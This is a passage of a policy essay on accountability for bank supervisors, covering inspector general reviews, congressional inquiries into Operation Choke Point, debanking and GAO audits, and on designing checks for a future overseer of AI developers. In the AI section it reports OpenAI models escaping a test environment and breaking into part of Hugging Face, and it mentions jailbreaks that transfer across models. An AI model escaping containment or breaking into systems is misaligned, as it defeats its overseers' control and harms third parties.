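The FBI already had internal accuracy reviews, but it told field offices in advance which applications it would check, so agents could complete a file before reviewers saw it. The reviews still found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, but headquarters had apparently not used the results to look for a pattern.

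Random sampling is best at finding common faults. If 5% of a supervisor's letters contained an improper request, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 40%. The worst abuses may be rarer still. The FDIC supervised 4,138 banks at the end of 2014, so if the three refund lenders had been among them, a random sample of 25 would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of the three. The FDIC's auditors found these lenders because they had selected banks partly by line of business.

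### Reviews that begin automatically

Federal law also requires an inquiry, called a material loss review, when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. No one has to request it. The IG of the agency that supervised the bank must report within six months on why the bank's problems caused the loss, how the agency supervised the bank, and how to prevent similar losses.

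Inspector general reviews are a valuable check on leniency because a bank will not complain that its supervisor is too gentle. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve chose to publish Michael Barr's review of its own work, but its inspector general was required to conduct a review. The inspector general reported in September 2023 that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and complexity. The estimated loss to the deposit insurance fund was about $16 billion.

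Every material loss review concerns a bank that failed, so the inspector general will usually ask why supervisors did not act sooner. No law requires a similar review when a bank drops a lawful customer after a telephone call from an examiner. Supervisors therefore have reason to err on the side of pressure, as the FDIC's defence of the lower ratings suggests. Congress could correct the imbalance by requiring a review whenever several banks leave the same lawful business within a year of contact with their supervisor. Inspectors general would find an innocent explanation in many of these cases, but they also do in many reviews of failed banks.

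### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 IGs by email, citing "changing priorities". A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed, case-specific reasons, and he had given none. The FDIC's IG was not among those dismissed. In February he dismissed Paul Martin, the IG of the US Agency for International Development, the day after Martin's office published a report critical of the administration's freeze on foreign aid.

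Eight of the IGs dismissed in January sued. Ana Reyes, the judge in the pause letter lawsuit, ruled in September 2025 that the president had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The ruling confirmed that a president must give notice but did little to deter one from ignoring that duty.

The executive's argument that the president should be free to remove IGs starts with the Constitution, which gives him the executive power. An IG can demand documents, interview officials and ruin careers, and voters can hold someone responsible for her conduct only if the president can remove her. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down limits on dismissing the single head of a federal agency for similar reasons. The Justice Department had objected as early as 1977 that making a president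 explain an IG's removal to Congress would intrude on his powers. In 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed all the IGs he had inherited, though he later rehired some.

Defenders of the IGs reply that an IG makes no policy and commands nobody outside her office. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court allowed Congress to limit the removal of a prosecutor with narrow duties. The notice rule restricts the president less, because it delays a dismissal by a month without preventing it. This seems a good defense of the notice rule, but a weaker one of a law that would let a president dismiss an IG only for misconduct. Free removal also has a practical drawback, because the public has less reason to believe an IG who clears a president if he can dismiss any IG who embarrasses him.

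A government can weaken IGs without dismissing them. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that serves all the IGs, and Oversight.gov, the website where IGs publish reports, went offline. The budget office accused IGs of corruption and partisanship. It released some of the money after two senior Republican senators, Charles Grassley and Susan Collins, objected.

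Presidents can also leave IG posts empty. Fred Gibson, who signed the 2016 report on refund loans, was the acting IG. In October 2016, after three years in the role, he used a statement published by the FDIC Office of Inspector General to ask Congress to help give the office permanent leadership. His report shows that an acting IG can be tough on an agency, but one who hopes for a permanent appointment has reason not to offend the people who will decide it. The Treasury's IG, who oversees the OCC's work, left in 2019, and the post still had no confirmed holder when Trump returned to office.

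A House bill of 2021 was the most complete reform to pass either chamber. It would have limited the removal of IGs to listed causes such as misconduct or neglect of duty, let IGs compel testimony from former officials, and given the Justice Department's IG authority over complaints against its lawyers. The 2022 law kept the duty to explain removals and restricted who could serve as an acting IG, but left out those three changes. The power to compel testimony would have helped the FDIC's auditors in 2015, and it raises fewer constitutional doubts than limiting removal.

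## What Congress and its auditors can see and publish

A congressional committee can compel former officials to testify and can publish a supervisor's confidential records without the supervisor's consent. An inspector general usually has neither power. Members of Congress also have a reason to look for abuses, mainly those by the other party, because they face voters.

### Four ways to get the records

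Most congressional inquiries start with a letter. In January 2014, Republicans Darrell Issa, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, and Jim Jordan, who chaired one of its subcommittees, asked the Justice Department for its documents on Operation Choke Point and received 853 pages. In June they asked the FDIC and received more than 7,500 pages, some with the banks' names blacked out. FOIA did not require those redactions, since it expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. But an agency that cooperates voluntarily chooses what to send, and committee staff may not know what is missing.

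If the agency refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, which most House chairs can do without the minority's consent. Enforcing a subpoena against the executive is slow. A criminal contempt case depends on a prosecutor who works for the president, and a civil suit can last longer than the Congress that filed it. The House sued in 2012 for Justice Department papers on Fast and Furious, a failed operation to trace smuggled guns, and the case ended only in 2019.

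A closed briefing is quicker but gives staff little they can check. In September 2013 a senior Justice Department official told congressional staff that Choke Point did not single out any industry. The official would not say what rate of returned payments triggered an investigation, or who held the attorney general's delegated subpoena power, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014). The administration may also discourage a witness. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing (2015), a subcommittee chairman accused the White House of interfering with a meeting between committee staff and a former FDIC acting general counsel, who attended anyway.

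The fourth route is an audit by the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. Section 714 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code gives the GAO access to bank supervisors' records, including samples of examination reports with the examiners' working papers and correspondence. The auditors need the supervisor's written consent to examine an open bank on site. They generally may not review the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, which the statute defines to include the discount window. Since 2010, however, they have been able to audit discount window loans and emergency programmes for a few purposes, such as checking the collateral or looking for favouritism.

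The GAO may not publicly identify an open bank, and it may publicly name a bank's customer only if the bank has closed and the customer had a controlling influence over it. A report could therefore never name a payday lender that lost its account because of an examiner's request, even if the bank later failed. The GAO may give such names to the congressional committees that oversee banking, but it must withhold the names of Federal Reserve borrowers even from Congress until the Federal Reserve publishes them.

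These limits make the GAO better at finding weaknesses across many banks than at exposing a single case early enough to affect the outcome. It could name Silicon Valley Bank in April 2023 because the bank had closed. Its preliminary review, published seven weeks after the failure, found that supervisors had seen the bank's problems but had not escalated them in time.

### What stops a committee from publishing

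The law does very little to stop a committee from publishing what it obtains. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone outside Congress from holding members to account for their legislative acts. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected him and the aide who helped him, but not his arrangement with a private publisher. A senator could read out a bank's confidential rating with the same protection.

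Congress is restrained mainly by its own rules and its members' caution. A House committee must vote before releasing evidence it took in closed session, but the majority can win that vote. For papers received by letter, the chair can usually release them without a vote. House rules also give every member access to committee records in principle, so a secret shared with a committee may reach hundreds of people. Members have reason to be careful, because voters would blame them if a disclosure caused a bank run, and a supervisor whose secrets had leaked would probably share less next time.

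### Two reports on Operation Choke Point

The House Oversight Committee's first report, published on 29 May 2014, concluded that Choke Point mainly targeted payday lenders, despite the Justice Department's public denials. In an internal status report of September 2013, officials recognised that banks might have dropped legitimate lenders, but thought it was up to those lenders to persuade the banks that their business was lawful. The committee also argued that the department was misusing a 1989 law meant to punish fraud against banks. Officials conceded in an internal memo that the banks under investigation had "not suffered any actual losses".

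One of the report's key findings goes further than its evidence. The report says officials believed eliminating short-term online lending would be a "significant accomplishment" for consumers. In the passage it relies on, officials were describing banks that had examined online payday lenders, found substantial doubts about whether their business was legal, and stopped processing their payments. Readers can see the difference only because the report prints the passage.

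Publishing the papers also had a drawback. According to American Banker, one memo revealed for the first time that the department had opened criminal investigations into four payment processors and a bank. The memo did not name them, but a firm that had received a subpoena might have guessed that it was one of them.

The second report, the House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's Involvement in "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), was published on 8 December. It quotes FDIC emails that show a strong dislike of payday lending. One official wanted the chairman's letters to Congress to mention pornography whenever they discussed payday lenders, to convey how unsavoury the businesses were.

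The drafts of the FDIC's guidance to banks are better evidence than the emails, because banks acted on the guidance. In a December 2011 draft, the FDIC listed risky types of merchants but told banks to judge each relationship on its own facts, and acknowledged that some of the activities might be legitimate. It kept the list in the final version but dropped both qualifications. The committee also found restrictions on business with gun dealers in private agreements with the FDIC and in policies that banks had submitted under consent orders. Some of these agreements and policies prohibited processing gun dealers' payments altogether.

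The committee had papers from two agencies and could check one set against the other. In April 2014 the FDIC's acting general counsel, Richard Osterman, told a House committee that his agency had no substantive part in Choke Point. The Justice Department's documents contradicted him. In July he acknowledged that FDIC lawyers had discussed legal theories with the department and reviewed documents about FDIC-supervised banks.

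The inquiry seems to have had some effect even before the second report. The FDIC withdrew its list of risky merchants on 28 July 2014, seven weeks after the committee asked for the agency's papers. *This Document Proves Operation Choke Point Exists (If You Had Any Doubt)* (Bolar, 2014) reported that on 17 October the committee released a 20-month-old letter from the Chicago regional office to an Ohio bank about payday lending. Six days after the release, members of Congress made the request that led to the inspector general's audit.

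Democrats objected mainly that Republicans were playing down fraud. At a hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent?* (2014), Hank Johnson pointed out that Choke Point had produced only one complaint against a bank, Four Oaks in North Carolina. The bank had allegedly earned $850,000 in fees while ignoring thousands of complaints about unauthorised withdrawals. At another hearing, published as the House Financial Services Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2015), Al Green suggested that one reversed payment may be a mistake but 10,000 might call for an investigation. But Bob Goodlatte, the Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said that 11 Democrats as well as 12 Republicans had written to the supervisors with concerns about lawful businesses.

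The May report includes none of these objections. House rules let members add dissenting views to a report their committee votes to approve, but this was a staff report, which needs no vote.

### Why the committee and the inspectors disagreed

Nine months after the committee's second report, the FDIC's inspector general agreed with the committee that FDIC officials disliked payday lending and had pressed banks about it, but disagreed on most other points.

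| Question | House Oversight Committee, 2014 | FDIC inspector general, 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What part did the FDIC play in Choke Point? | An active partner | "Inconsequential" to its direction and outcome |
| Did the FDIC use its list against merchants? | Yes, officials meant it to change banks' decisions | No evidence of targeting, though some bank executives felt discouraged |
| Did it press banks to avoid gun dealers? | Yes, through agreements and policies | No instance found in the banks studied |
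| How many banks were affected over payday lenders? | More than 80 ended relationships | Officials raised concerns about payment processing at three |
| Why did officials act? | Personal hostility | A shared belief that the FDIC's leaders disliked the business |

On the first question, the committee asked how closely the FDIC worked with prosecutors, while the inspector general asked whether that work changed Operation Choke Point. FDIC lawyers had access to the Justice Department's Choke Point database but spent little time on the operation. That would be consistent with the FDIC being eager to help but having little influence.

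Differences in evidence explain more of the gap. The committee relied heavily on papers that the FDIC had selected, while the auditors also interviewed bank executives. The committee's figure of 80 came from a newspaper story about the payday lenders' lawsuit, and a count of closed accounts does not show why banks closed them. According to Manatt's *Operation Choke Point Litigation Stirs Up Lawmaker Concern*, the FDIC later suggested in that suit that investigations of one notorious lender, Scott Tucker, had scared banks away from the industry. The auditors' figure of three may well be too low. The FDIC Office of Inspector General acknowledged that the agency did not centrally track its letters to banks about payment processing, so nobody could count them. The committee may have had better evidence on gun dealers, because the auditors' small sample could easily miss agreements with other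 banks.

Politics probably influenced how each side explained officials' motives. The committee blamed "personal animus", while the inspector general's explanation arguably reflects worse on the FDIC's leaders. Emails unsealed in the lawsuit support the idea of an unwritten policy. *Newly Unsealed Documents Show Top FDIC Officials Running Operation Choke Point*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes staff trying to dissuade the chairman from referring to a "de facto" policy against payday lending.

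The committee's legal argument against the Justice Department was weaker. American Banker reported that the department's Office of Professional Responsibility cleared the department's lawyers in 2015 and wrote that every court to consider the question had allowed the 1989 law to cover frauds in which the bank itself lost nothing. Anyone who doubts the office's independence can check that claim against the court rulings.

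### The London Whale

Congress made better use of supervisory records when both parties worked together. In early 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase's London office, nicknamed the "London Whale" for the size of their trades, bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructed what happened from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Investigators also read the OCC's non-public examination materials and supervisory letters. The published report cites one confidential OCC document as a sealed exhibit, so the public could see that it existed but not read it.

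The investigators found that the bank had misled the OCC, but also that the OCC had ignored warnings in its own files:

- In the first half of 2011 the bank reported that the unit had breached its stress limits eight times. The OCC did not follow up.
- Later that year the OCC learned that the unit had made about $400 million, but did not ask how.
- In January 2012 the bank told the OCC about a new risk model, which cut the unit's measured risk by half overnight. The OCC did not ask why.
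- In February and March the bank left key data about the unit out of its regular reports. The OCC noticed only after the press exposed the trades in April.

In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio's net size tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion. A log of the OCC's requests to the bank would have shown little of this. The GAO could not have published such a report, because it named an open bank.

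The investigation still had limits. Four former employees in London declined interviews, and the subcommittee could not subpoena them because they lived abroad. The subcommittee also began investigating only after the losses were public. JPMorgan had $2.4 trillion in assets and could withstand the publicity, but a small bank with the same problems might have faced a run.

Carl Levin, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee while his party held the White House, which shows that a majority will sometimes investigate its own party's regulators. The investigation was probably easier because the losses were already news and the bank took most of the blame. John McCain was the senior Republican. Staff from both parties wrote the report together, and claims are harder to exaggerate when both sides must agree to them.

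### Debanking under a friendly administration

The House inquiry into crypto and banking had no such discipline. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2025) sent more than 20 letters, reviewed thousands of pages and held two hearings. In their staff report, they accuse the Biden administration's regulators of driving crypto firms out of the banking system. "Debanking" is the popular term for closing an account because the bank considers the customer a financial, legal or reputational risk.

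The pause letters support much of the report's criticism, but the committee did little to make them public. It held its first hearing on 9 March 2023, when Republicans controlled the House and the FDIC had already sent most of the letters. The letters became public through Coinbase's lawsuit, and the committee's report cites the copies that the FDIC released in February 2025. The report cites a podcast for its claim that at least 30 firms and people lost bank accounts.

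At the committee's second hearing, in February 2025, witnesses raised the more basic problem that a regulator can make a bank stop something without ever telling it to (Axios, *House GOP hears crypto firms on Operation Choke Point 2.0*, 2025). That would be equally true of the regulators then in office. In August 2025 President Trump ordered supervisors to look for banks that had dropped customers for political reasons and to penalise them. Banks may respond by keeping customers they have good reason to drop. The report instead commends the administration for ending debanking. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, praised the committee's staff (OCC, 2025) on 1 December 2025, the day the report was released (Office of Rep. Dan Meuser, *Meuser, Hill Expose Coordinated Debanking by Biden Administration*, 2025).

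### Telling only a few members

One way to limit leaks is to tell fewer people. US law requires the president to report covert operations to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. If the Senate committee wants to publish a secret and the president objects, the full Senate can decide, which is a better safeguard than leaving the choice to a chair.

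People who receive restricted briefings can do little with what they learn. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told a few congressional leaders about a warrantless surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. He put a sealed copy in a safe. The public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

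In September 2002, the CIA briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees on its harsh interrogation of prisoners, but most members heard nothing until September 2006. The Senate committee later reviewed about six million pages and published a summary in December 2014. It found that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed its conclusions.

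Congress partly fixed this in 2010. When the president limits a briefing on a covert operation to the eight leaders, he must now give written reasons, and the other committee members must receive a general description. After 180 days he must give the whole committee access or explain again why he won't. Under a similar rule for bank supervision, members would at least learn that a secret existed.

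The European Parliament has an even more restricted arrangement with the ECB. The head of the ECB's supervisory arm appears at public hearings and, on request, also meets privately with the chair and vice-chairs of the Parliament's economic committee. Everyone present signs a declaration of secrecy, and nobody may take minutes or speak to the press afterwards. Because these posts are shared among political groups, members from several parties can attend. But the ECB chooses what to tell them, and without minutes a later committee cannot check whether it was true.

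The European Court of Auditors, the EU's counterpart to the GAO, could have provided that check, but it argued with the ECB for years over access to documents. EU law lets the auditors examine the "operational efficiency" of the ECB's management, and the ECB read those words narrowly. The auditors complained in 2016 that the ECB had withheld much of the evidence they needed. In 2018 they said they could not judge how well the ECB had managed real banking crises because it would not show them the relevant files.

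The ECB and the European Court of Auditors agreed on terms for sharing documents in 2019. In 2023 the auditors published a study of the ECB's supervision of credit risk, based on files from a sample of ten banks. They found that the ECB had not raised capital requirements enough for the riskiest banks and had not escalated firmly when weaknesses persisted. The private meetings were available throughout this period, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone raised this problem at them.

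### When the majority will not look

The main defect of congressional oversight is that the majority decides what to investigate. It may leave the president's agencies alone if it is allied with him, or publish whatever suits its case if it opposes him. The president's opponents controlled the House in 38 of the 58 years from 1969 to 2026, so most administrations eventually faced a hostile committee. But the party of every president who took office from 1993 onwards controlled the House for at least his first two years, and the FDIC sent most of its pause letters during one of those periods.

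The most direct remedy is to give the minority its own right to records. A 1928 law already requires agencies to provide information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five of its Senate counterpart, but agencies have often refused. House Democrats sued in 2017 for records about Donald Trump's lease of a federal building for his Washington hotel. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that they could sue, but they dropped the case in 2023 and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling. A new law would need to cover the banking committees and explicitly let members enforce it in court.

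Minority access also matters when the majority has already obtained the records. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Issues Statement on Latest Issa Document Leak* (2014) accused Issa of releasing a "cherry-picked" excerpt of an email about the 2012 attack on Americans in Benghazi. The statement came a week before his committee's first Choke Point report. The Democrats also complained that Republicans had withheld Benghazi documents from them, although House rules entitle the minority to equitable access. Congress could require any committee that publishes supervisory records to give its minority members the same files beforehand and print their reply in the same report. The minority would also choose its excerpts selectively, but readers could compare the two selections.

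Wider access to bank-specific letters increases the number of people who could leak them. It would be safer to let a few members from each party read the letters in a secure room, and to require a vote of the whole committee before anyone published them. The minority could also ask the GAO to investigate, since the GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as the chair's.

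But the minority has to know there is something to request. Mandatory periodic reports would help, and they would continue whichever party held the majority. The Federal Reserve already has to report its emergency lending to the two banking committees within seven days of authorising it, with updates every 30 days. If the Fed's chair asks for confidentiality, only the committees' leaders, from both parties, may see the borrowers' names.

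Suppose the FDIC had been required to report, within 15 days of the end of each quarter, how many banks it had asked to halt or delay a lawful activity. Congress would have learned of the first pause letter by 15 April 2022, 18 months before the inspector general revealed that such letters existed. Republicans on the banking committees, then in the minority, could have asked to read the letters while the banks were still waiting for answers.

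Such a report is only as reliable as the records behind it, as the FDIC's seventeen empty reports on account closures showed. Inspectors general would therefore need to audit those records, as the JAWBONE Act proposes for its logs. A majority in Congress could still ignore the reports or repeal the duty to send them, but repeal would need a public vote.

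## Which checks would suit an overseer of AI developers

No agency yet supervises AI developers as closely as the OCC supervises national banks, but governments have started to collect the developers' secrets. The laws that allow this contain few checks on the officials who will hold those secrets.

### What developers report and who can read it

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The law exempts all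 these reports from the state's public records act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

From January 2027, the office will produce a yearly summary of incidents with the names removed, so readers won't learn which models were involved, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out.

SB 53 is stricter with developers than with the state. A developer that redacts a safety document it has to publish must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to record what it asks a developer to do, release any incident report after a fixed period, or let anyone review how it handled a report. California's state auditor could look into the office, but usually acts at the request of legislators.

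SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or at least a billion dollars of damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt, so whether the law required a report probably depends on a clause about models that deceive their own developer. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the incident, and notes doubts about whether American state laws suit such events.

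New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to receive confidential incident reports. Maria Vullo headed that department when she allegedly pressed insurers to drop a gun group. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the office's anonymised yearly reports begin in 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The Act does not require the office to log its own requests. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department has broad power to write rules, so it could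 adopt a logging rule before the office opens. A later head could repeal the rule, but someone would probably notice.

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect companies' trade secrets, including source code. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a general pattern in which the most sensitive information goes to the fewest people, while the public gets a summary of a model's training data. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because it permits disclosure only where "strictly necessary". In the article itself, those words limit what an authority may request from a company, not what it may disclose, and that limit is useful against speculative requests. Article 78 sets no date for releasing anything. The European Commission's managers must publish their meetings with lobbyists, but an exception for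 administrative procedures probably covers most supervisory contact.

The American and British government institutes that test unreleased models rely on voluntary agreements with developers. The American institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It described early access to models and joint research but did not mention a contact log, a date for publishing records or outside review. It also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, and a contact log should record such exchanges. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, so that department's inspector general can audit it.

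| Measure | Must officials log their requests? | Dated release | Outside review of the officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Only under general state law |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Anonymous yearly report from 2028 | Only under general state law |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | No | None | Only under general EU law |
| JAWBONE Act (a bill) | Yes, for requests about content | Summaries within months | Inspectors general, every two years |

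Of the measures in the table, only the JAWBONE Act, the bill on officials who informally press private firms, would require a log. It covers contacts about what an AI provider's systems may say, so a call about a developer's security or customers might fall outside it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine *Reason*. FOIA and the Federal Records Act would cover the new department automatically. The law on inspectors general lists the departments it covers, so the new department would get a presidentially appointed inspector general only if Congress added it.

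### Pressure with and without paperwork

In autumn 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies. It sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, Curi (2026) reported the next day in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Her source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

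An FTC demand of this kind is far easier to check than a bank examiner's suggestion. By law, it must describe the conduct under investigation and name the legal provision at issue, and a commissioner must sign it under a resolution of the commission. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the FTC generally publishes such petitions. The company is also normally free to tell the press about the demand. The documents it hands over stay confidential and exempt from FOIA, though congressional committees can obtain them. An AI overseer could also keep what it collects confidential without hiding who requested it or why.

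The FTC's paperwork still does not show how it chose its targets and timing. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. The timing may have been a coincidence. Congress designed the commission to have members from both parties, who might have noticed if the timing was deliberate, but President Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025.

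Open pressure is also easier to fight in court. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts. Anthropic could challenge the designation because it was a formal act, and the judge would have had much less to review if the department had instead telephoned one of the company's customers.

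Twelve days after that ruling, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of five large banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public. Ovais Rehman Shah writes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, that the meeting produced no written record. If one of the banks is hacked, shareholders may sue its directors for ignoring the warning, and nobody will be able to prove what the officials said.

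Shah proposes that officials write a confidential summary of any such meeting and send it to everyone who attended. He acknowledges that agencies have reasons to avoid this, since opponents in a lawsuit can demand written records, and a record can limit what an official may do next time. He responds that each bank's lawyers are already writing their own version, which the officials can't correct. The summary would help the banks and a later investigator, but not the public.

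### Supervising AI developers like banks

Some researchers want an AI overseer to do more than receive reports. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. At first they might only spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch, require changes or revoke a licence.

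Wills argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date, whereas supervisors can learn as the technology changes. He adds that companies will cooperate if they know that openness can lead to lighter oversight. Banks respond to the same incentive, but Vullo allegedly abused her power to offer a firm leniency.

He lists arbitrary decisions, excessive deference to industry, expanding scope and leaks among the risks, but thinks careful design and good hiring can contain them. His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, concedes that supervisors have real power with "(at times) limited accountability or oversight". Good hiring is a weak safeguard against this, because the FDIC officials who pressed banks over payday lenders seem mostly to have believed they were doing their jobs.

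*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how such a regime might work. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. The essay counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, few enough for each to have its own team, and suggests that the companies pay for the supervision through fees. An older proposal, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The LessWrong essay treats this as less important than continuous access to information. It also acknowledges that supervision makes examiners more likely to adopt a company's outlook, because they spend every day with its staff.

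Two Wharton professors, Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), presented the idea to a wider audience in the *Wall Street Journal* in May. A personal blog post, *Experts Everywhere* (2026), quotes their claim that bank supervision offers the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI companies. The post objects to giving the task to another body of experts and says that Congress is at least more malleable than an agency. Voters can remove a senator more easily than an examiner, so the objection has some force. But Congress can't inspect a model's safeguards every week, and an agency that logged its contacts and released its records on a set date would be less remote from voters than the kind the post objects to.

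Some bank specialists aren't sure that supervision works well even for banks. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) takes up the question after the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal size.

AI companies have offered a weaker version of the bank model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of its own risk staff, and publish their findings with limited redactions. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that the comparison fails because a bank supervisor can stop a line of business, limit growth or force out managers, while these evaluators could only investigate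 and report. If the company also chose the evaluators and could ignore them, she said, they would closely resemble an internal compliance department. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed her comments.

Hill is right about the power evaluators lack, but lacking it makes them safer in one respect, because an evaluator who can't delay a launch has little means of forcing a developer to drop a customer. An overseer needs more checks as its powers grow, and a body that can revoke licences needs most of these checks from its first day.

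*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms that would make such evaluators more independent. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Serious problems would go to the company's board and, if that failed, eventually to the government. The two assessments so far were much smaller. In March 2026 one person from the research group METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face break-in, and could not query the model involved.

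The overseer might be a private body rather than a government agency. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. FOIA, the Federal Records Act and the law on inspectors general apply to federal agencies, so they would not automatically cover a private overseer. Courts have also generally treated FINRA as a private actor, which could defeat a customer's claim under the *Vullo* decision. Congress would have to write each check into the new body's charter. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that month that early design choices would decide whether such a body worked. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right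 Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warns against leaving those choices to Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies have an interest in a lenient overseer, and perhaps also in one that burdens smaller competitors.

### How AI secrets age

A bank's secrets mostly stop being dangerous to publish once the bank has recovered or failed. An AI overseer's secrets would stay dangerous for very different lengths of time, so a single publication delay would be too long for some and too short for others.

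A developer's plan to launch a model is valuable to competitors only until the launch. The training methods behind the model could stay valuable for years, until competitors work them out.

Security flaws are dangerous until someone repairs them. Claude Mythos Preview found one defect that had been in basic software for 27 years, according to Notice & Comment. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw, but AI models can be harder to repair. A trick that gets one model to ignore its restrictions may also work on its successors, and a developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The overseer should therefore wait for the repair before publishing a flaw. Keeping the flaw secret for more than a year should require the agreement of someone outside the agency. Otherwise, an official could hide an embarrassing flaw indefinitely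 by claiming that it was still being repaired.

Some technical details may never be safe to publish. Suppose an overseer tests whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and the model gives instructions that work. The virus will be no less dangerous in 25 years. The instructions could even become more dangerous, since a partial recipe that only a specialist could follow today may be enough for a novice with a better AI assistant in 2030. American secrecy rules already make a similar distinction. Most classified records become public automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies, but secret data on nuclear weapon design does not.

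An official's request rarely needs so much protection. An entry could read, "3 May 2028: asked the developer to suspend one customer's access, under the overseer's power to limit biological risks." A reader would learn when the official made the request and on what authority, but nothing about viruses. The evidence can stay in a sealed annex with its own commitment.

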